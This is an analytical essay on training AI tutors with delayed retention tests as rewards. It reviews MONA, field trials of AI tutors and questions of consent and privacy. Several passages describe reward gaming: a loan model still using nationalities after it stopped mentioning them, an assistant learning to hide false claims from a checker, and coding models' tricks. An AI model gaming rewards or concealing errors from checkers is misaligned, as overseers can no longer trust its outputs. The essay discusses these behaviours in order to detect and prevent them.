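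Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent a single bad action that an overseer likes, such as a flattering reply. It can also keep an assistant from learning methods that work for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. In early 2025, they advised developers to monitor existing systems and correct problems as they appeared, and to reserve MONA for more capable systems or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

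Part of the disagreement is about two kinds of horizon. For retention, the horizon is the time until the test, while for MONA it is the number of later actions that affect an action's reward. One explanation followed by a test two weeks later involves a long wait but only one action. A developer could therefore reward only the explanation and leave reviews to a separate scheduler that training can't change. The assistant would then get no credit for sending a reminder on day 13.

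This would still be riskier than MONA because the reward would depend on what the learner did. Just as the loan model influenced the frozen one, an explanation could get around the scheduler by telling the learner to keep the answer on a sticky note until the test. But the approach seems a reasonable compromise for vocabulary, where people judge explanations badly and an overseer can easily spot a sticky note.

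### Which defences help

If a test mostly asks for simple definitions, training on thousands of results would favour preparing people for those, even if the assistant never saw the questions. Varying the questions is therefore more useful than hiding them. Some could ask for the French word, some for the English one, and others could use the word in a sentence.

Varying the test date would help too. In the earlier example, the reminder on day 13 raised recall on day 14 by 66 percentage points. If learners were equally likely to take the test after 3, 7, 14 or 30 days, the same reminder would raise average recall by only 20 points. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) supports a related approach for predicted rewards. Predicting several user behaviours at several delays, instead of one reaction, makes it easier to see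 when training has improved one number by a trick. A developer could similarly check whether a rise in recall at two weeks comes with a rise at two months.

Some tests should never affect the reward. If the reward keeps rising but scores on these tests don't, the assistant has probably learned to raise the reward without teaching better. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend reporting such withheld measures and publishing what a perfect score would look like. Before training, a developer could also work out which lesson would earn the most reward and ask a teacher whether it was a good one, a check that five identical activities would have failed.

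Transfer tasks make it harder to succeed by memorising one question. For example, a learner might read a short news story about an *avocat* and explain what the person did. The Indian trial suggests that rewards can improve performance on unfamiliar questions, but an assistant trained on many news stories could start drilling learners on those too. Testing learners on new problems also doesn't ensure good teaching, since the EDUARDO tutor trained without gates still gave away many solutions.

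Accuracy needs a separate check, since a learner can pass a retention test while believing something false. Failing that check should cancel the reward instead of lowering an average, or a sufficiently memorable falsehood could still earn a high reward. The adaptivity metric shows how an average can rise while one part of it collapses. If a language model checks accuracy, it should probably assess short passages, because *To Align Long, Plan Short* also cites evidence that such judges become much less accurate as interactions get longer.

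Training against a checker can also teach the assistant to hide false claims from it instead of making fewer of them. The loan model similarly stopped mentioning nationalities but kept using them. A second checker, kept out of training, would show whether false claims had become rarer or just harder for the first one to detect.

Developers can also limit how far they optimise, for example with a stronger KL penalty or by stopping early, but a smaller change to the model may not be enough. In the lesson-plan study, even the smallest of four update sizes produced completely repetitive plans.

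Stopping early requires knowing when the gaming will begin. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a few smaller training runs to predict when a coding model's detectable tricks will become dominant in a larger one. The predicted midpoint was off by 11.3%, which would be accurate enough to help a developer choose a safer training set-up. The initial rate of tricks alone wasn't enough to predict this. But the method needs a reliable way to detect the trick, and code is easier to check than an explanation. With real learners and a two-week test, even the smaller runs could take months.

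## Can deployed assistants supply the data, and which conversations should it judge?

Deployed assistants have far more users than any educational experiment could recruit. In principle, a developer could test some of them weeks after a conversation and use the results as a reward. Recent trials of deployed tutors show that schools and universities can provide trustworthy outcomes, such as supervised exam results. But nobody can tell from an exam result which of a tutor's many answers helped.

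### Three trials in real courses

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland tested an AI tutor before deciding whether to offer it to all its students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*) randomly assigned some of 30 instructors to add the tutor to their courses. Barshay (2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*) reports that 15 were assigned to do so. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and used course materials that the instructor selected.

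In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. In randomly chosen grades, students behind in maths used the website and the tutor during their daily remedial sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and practice software.

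In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) had instructors design AI tools, such as practice tutors and role-plays, for their own classes. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools either immediately or a term later.

| | Maryland course tutor | Khanmigo in Tennessee | Instructors' own tools |
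|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,379 | about 2,500 | 7,200 |
| Units assigned at random | 30 instructors | 53 grades within schools | 55 classes |
| Outcome | Final course grade | The district's regular maths test | Exams without AI, mostly supervised |
| Length | One semester | Two school years | Three semesters |
| Effect in standard deviations | −0.37 | +0.06 per school year | +0.32 |

The Maryland figure compares sections of the same course. Across all courses the estimate was −0.29, which was not significant at the 5% level. Students with the tutor also participated much less in online course activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes (by 0.90 standard deviations). Course grades often include marks for such work, so grades may have fallen partly because students handed in less, not only because they learned less. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students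 who were the first in their family to attend university.

Li and colleagues think their tools succeeded because instructors knew what their classes needed. That is plausible, but the Maryland instructors also chose their tutor's materials and teaching mode. The studies also measured different outcomes, which may explain some of the difference in their results. Course evaluations didn't change detectably at the 19 universities, so a developer who relied on ratings would have missed the improvement in exam results.

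In Tennessee, the AI tutor, Khanmigo, may have contributed nothing to the gains in scores. Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, and each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor estimated 0.005 on average, and 0.009 in the classrooms that practised most efficiently. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but in the second year the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

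Low use is a common problem. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a study in which children used a reading tutor too little for researchers to tell whether it worked. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo use it. A reward based on conversations with these tutors would reflect the students who choose to ask for help, who may not be typical.

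### The wider evidence

Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the causal research up to June 2026 in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published by Stanford's SCALE Initiative. They found 52 sufficiently rigorous studies, 42 of which tested AI tools for students. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they had it do their work, but neither use consistently improved learning.

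The review found no evidence on whether gains last. In one study, 211 undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources, and the AI group knew more immediately afterward and a week later. In another, 58 high-school students did better with an interactive AI textbook than with a static one, and still did better three to seven days later. These intervals are useful for a first check, but a developer can't assume the advantage would last a month.

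Some results also conflict with common ideas about good tutoring. In a study of 199 college students, one group received the answer and an explanation immediately, while the other first got encouragement and hints. The students who had to wait felt more encouraged and independent, but scored lower on the test afterwards. In an earlier study in Turkish high schools, a tutor that gave hints had worked better than an ordinary chatbot. If the better approach varies with the task, a developer shouldn't instruct an assistant to withhold answers whenever someone wants to learn. Developers could measure outcomes to find out when an assistant should explain directly, though a test right after practice could again make the wrong method look better.

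### One grade for hundreds of messages

Exam results from these trials would be very poor training labels, because a course grade depends on lectures, homework and perhaps hundreds of messages from the tutor. It is already hard to divide one result among the messages in a single conversation. In Tennessee, the jokes that some students asked Khanmigo to tell would get the same small credit as its best explanations.

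The Maryland trial also made the wrong comparison for training, because it compared a tutor with no tutor, while training has to compare two ways of answering the same kind of question. Li and colleagues had tools covering 33 types of use, but they say the trial was too small to show which ones worked better.

Large numbers of students don't solve this when researchers assign whole classes. Students with the same instructor share the same lectures and marking, so their grades tend to be similar. The standard formula for the number of independently assigned students that would be equally informative is

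$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of students, $m$ is the number per instructor and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between instructors. Maryland had about 79 students per instructor. If $\rho$ were 0.1, its 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 independent students. That can be enough to detect a large effect of the whole tutor, but not to compare thousands of explanations.

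### Varying the answers and asking again later

Developers could get far more labels by randomly varying how the assistant answers and then testing each learner on what it explained. Khan Academy already varies the answers this way, according to *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor*. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it ran about 20 tests covering more than 15 million conversations with Khanmigo. Most of its experiments assign a version to each conversation rather than to each student, according to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), so the same student can get both versions.

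The main outcome is next-item correctness, which is whether the student gets the next problem on the same skill right without help. In one test, Khan Academy gave Khanmigo a summary of the problems the student had recently got right and wrong. This improved next-item correctness by 3.4% across 608,000 conversations. In another, Khanmigo offered a short review of earlier skills that the student hadn't mastered, which improved correctness by 2.7% across 1.36 million conversations. Adding examples of different problem types made no difference. Khan Academy also checks that a new version doesn't give away more answers or make more mathematical errors.

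This is much closer to what training needs, but the horizon is only a few minutes. The measure also leaves out students who don't try another problem in that session, so dropout can bias it. Oreopoulos and Low mention a smaller experiment in the same district in which AI help improved students' accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Next-item correctness may still be a good surrogate, but this result doesn't establish that.

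Khan Academy could find out by adding a few late questions. Suppose it chose one in 20 of the 608,000 conversations, asked those students another question on the same skill two weeks later and got answers from half of them. It would have about 7,600 late results for each version, close to the 8,000 needed to detect a two-point difference. In practice it would need more than 8,000, because some students would appear several times.

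Random assignment would also need to change slightly, so that the system chooses a version of the tutor once for each student and skill and keeps using it until the late question. If a student practised the same skill with one version on Monday and the other on Tuesday, researchers couldn't tell from a late answer which version had helped.

A practice website can easily put that question into a later session. A general assistant has to send the user a message or wait for them to come back. Waiting is less intrusive, but then the results come only from people who return.

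The logs would also have to link what the tutor said to how the student did afterward. Duolingo's and Anki's public data lack this link, but the Tennessee researchers matched students' messages to their exercise records for 563 students and about 100,000 exercise sessions. If the tutor's replies and some questions asked later were added, such records could become training data for explanations.

### What companies have measured over months

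OpenAI has announced the most ambitious programme, a measurement suite that uses classifiers to find "learning moments" in de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Other models grade each moment on whether the learner achieved their goal and whether ChatGPT taught well. A third set of graders follows the same learner over time to assess qualities such as persistence and planning. The suite also includes established tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking, which learners take through ChatGPT, and schools can add exam scores.

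These parts differ greatly in how useful they would be as a reward. Grades from a language model have the same weaknesses as other judgments of teaching quality. A general memory test might show that months of using ChatGPT had changed someone's memory, but it couldn't show which explanation had taught them *avocat*. Recall of earlier conversations would be the closest measure, but the announcement doesn't describe how OpenAI tests it.

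OpenAI has published little about learning over months. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's November report on working with governments in education, notes that the report does not yet include measured learning outcomes. It does include surveys from the first year of AI Leap, Estonia's national programme for AI in schools. Of 828 teachers who responded, 794 had used AI in their work, but 182 users rated the programme's learning app for students only 3.07 out of 5. OpenAI warns that use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning.

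OpenAI ran another trial with Bocconi University, with more than 1,000 participants. The company's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that access to ChatGPT improved students' work on a university assignment. That is a reasonable measure of ChatGPT as a tool for doing assignments, but it doesn't show what the students could do later without it.

Other organisations have published somewhat more direct evidence. Google and its partner Fab AI ran an eight-week trial of Gemini's Guided Learning in maths lessons, and Walker and colleagues list it among the studies with immediate gains. DiCerbo (2026) explains in *Kristen's Corner Winter 2026* that Khan Academy also counts how many skills students bring up to its "proficient" level. This count covers more learning than a single next question, but it still comes from practice on the website.

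Companies have an interest in measures that make their products look good. *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a post on a Durham University website, expresses suspicion of a company that gets mixed results from ordinary tests and then develops a new measure. OpenAI says it developed the measure because one exam can't show how learning changes over time, which is a sound reason. But the doubt will remain until outsiders can compare the suite's scores with later exam results. In its November report, OpenAI advises governments to require independent evaluations that a supplier can't refuse.

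### Which conversations should count?

Someone who gets a letter from a French lawyer may ask what *avocat* means and never need the word again. A student studying for an exam may ask the same question. A retention test would fairly judge the assistant's answer to the student. But if it also judged the answer to the letter's recipient, the assistant could lose reward for simply translating the word.

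One solution is to let users choose, for example by switching on a study mode. The developer then knows they want to learn and can ask permission to test them later. But few people may switch it on, and those who do are probably keener than most. A person's choice may also change when they get stuck. In the survey of Chinese secondary students described below, 66% said they would want hints if they got stuck, and only 3% the correct answer. In Tennessee, some students responded to Khanmigo's questions by demanding the answer. The groups aren't comparable, but people may well make a better choice before they start than in the middle of a hard problem.

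A school or employer could choose instead, so that every conversation on a school account counts as learning, including those of students who never open the settings. But students don't always ask questions in order to learn. About 74% of requests to the Maryland tutor sought information, explanations or solutions, compared with 11% for practice and test preparation and less than 1% for feedback on the student's own work. Some students probably wanted to know when an assignment was due, and there is no reason to test them on that two weeks later.

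Students can also avoid a strict tutor by opening a different chatbot, which a setting on the school's assistant can't prevent. A study in the Stanford review found signs that students on an American maths platform had done this. After ChatGPT appeared, they spent less time on text practice problems, which were easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They also did relatively worse on the text problems in supervised tests.

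A more flexible version, based on OpenAI's classifiers, would have a model decide from the conversation whether someone is trying to learn. This would work well when a person mentions an exam or asks for practice. It can't distinguish the student from the person with the letter when both type the same question, unless the assistant uses earlier conversations or asks what they want.

The remaining option is to make retention one reward among several in every conversation. The developer then has to decide how much a remembered word is worth compared with a quick answer. Suppose 20% of the people who ask about *avocat* want to learn the word and 80% only want a translation. Asking everyone to guess first raises each person's recall by 10 points but lowers the helpfulness score by 4 points for the 80%, or 3.2 points on average. If both rewards have equal weight, the assistant learns to quiz everybody.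 If the developer counts recall only for the people who want to learn, the average gain is 2 points, so the assistant learns to quiz nobody. To serve both groups well, it has to recognize which people want to learn.

Retention may deserve some weight even when people don't ask for it. The Stanford review includes a study in which AI helped Brazilian undergraduates finish a presentation faster but lowered their scores on a surprise test of the concepts. Some of them might have used AI differently if they had known. But an assistant that insists on teaching people who asked for something else takes a decision away from them, and adults often have good reasons to hand over a task.

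Retention should probably be rewarded only in conversations that count as learning. The setting in which the assistant is used should probably determine this by default, and the user should be able to change it. Other users could still benefit from what the assistant learns in those conversations. If mentioning "advocate" turns out to help people remember *avocat*, the assistant can add a brief mention of it to a plain translation without quizzing anyone.

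### Consent, privacy and the burden of testing

A retention label requires the developer to connect a conversation with a test weeks later, whereas a preference label can come from a single click. A code can link the two records without names, but over time the linked records would still become a history of what users, many of them children, didn't understand and what they forgot.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 students at three Chinese secondary schools which data an AI maths tutor could use:

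| Data | Students willing to share it |
|---|---|
| Steps in solving a problem | 74.5% |
| Frequent types of mistake | 73.0% |
| Time spent stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |
| None of these | 8.5% |

This is fairly encouraging for a retention reward, which mainly requires students' answers and mistakes and doesn't require monitoring their attention. But the students were considering data that the tutor would use to help them. They might feel differently about a company keeping the same data for weeks to train a product for other people, so a developer should ask for that permission separately.

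If people consent before the system assigns them explanations at random, the comparison between explanations remains fair, but it may not apply to people who refused. They could be less confident or more worried about their mistakes. People also need an easy way to refuse, which is hard to ensure when a school has chosen the assistant and a student needs it for class.

Consent should cover the random variation too. Giving some learners a worse explanation is easier to justify when the developer doesn't know which one is better and both would be acceptable in ordinary use. Outside reviewers can help check both conditions. AI Leap has published an independent risk assessment by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which considers data use and the programme's technology partners as well as teaching. The university is also OpenAI's partner in developing the learning measures, so it would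 be useful to add reviewers with no connection to the project.

Testing also takes people's time. Someone who gets 20 explanations a week would spend about ten minutes answering a 30-second question on each, but would answer only one question a week if the system tested one explanation in 20. Of the Chinese students, 52% preferred a tutor that noticed they were stuck and started with small hints, while 24% wanted help only when they asked for it. A later question offers less immediate help than a hint, so people should be able to postpone or skip it. But for someone who wants to remember *avocat*, trying to recall it two weeks later is also useful practice, especially if the assistant then shows the right answer.
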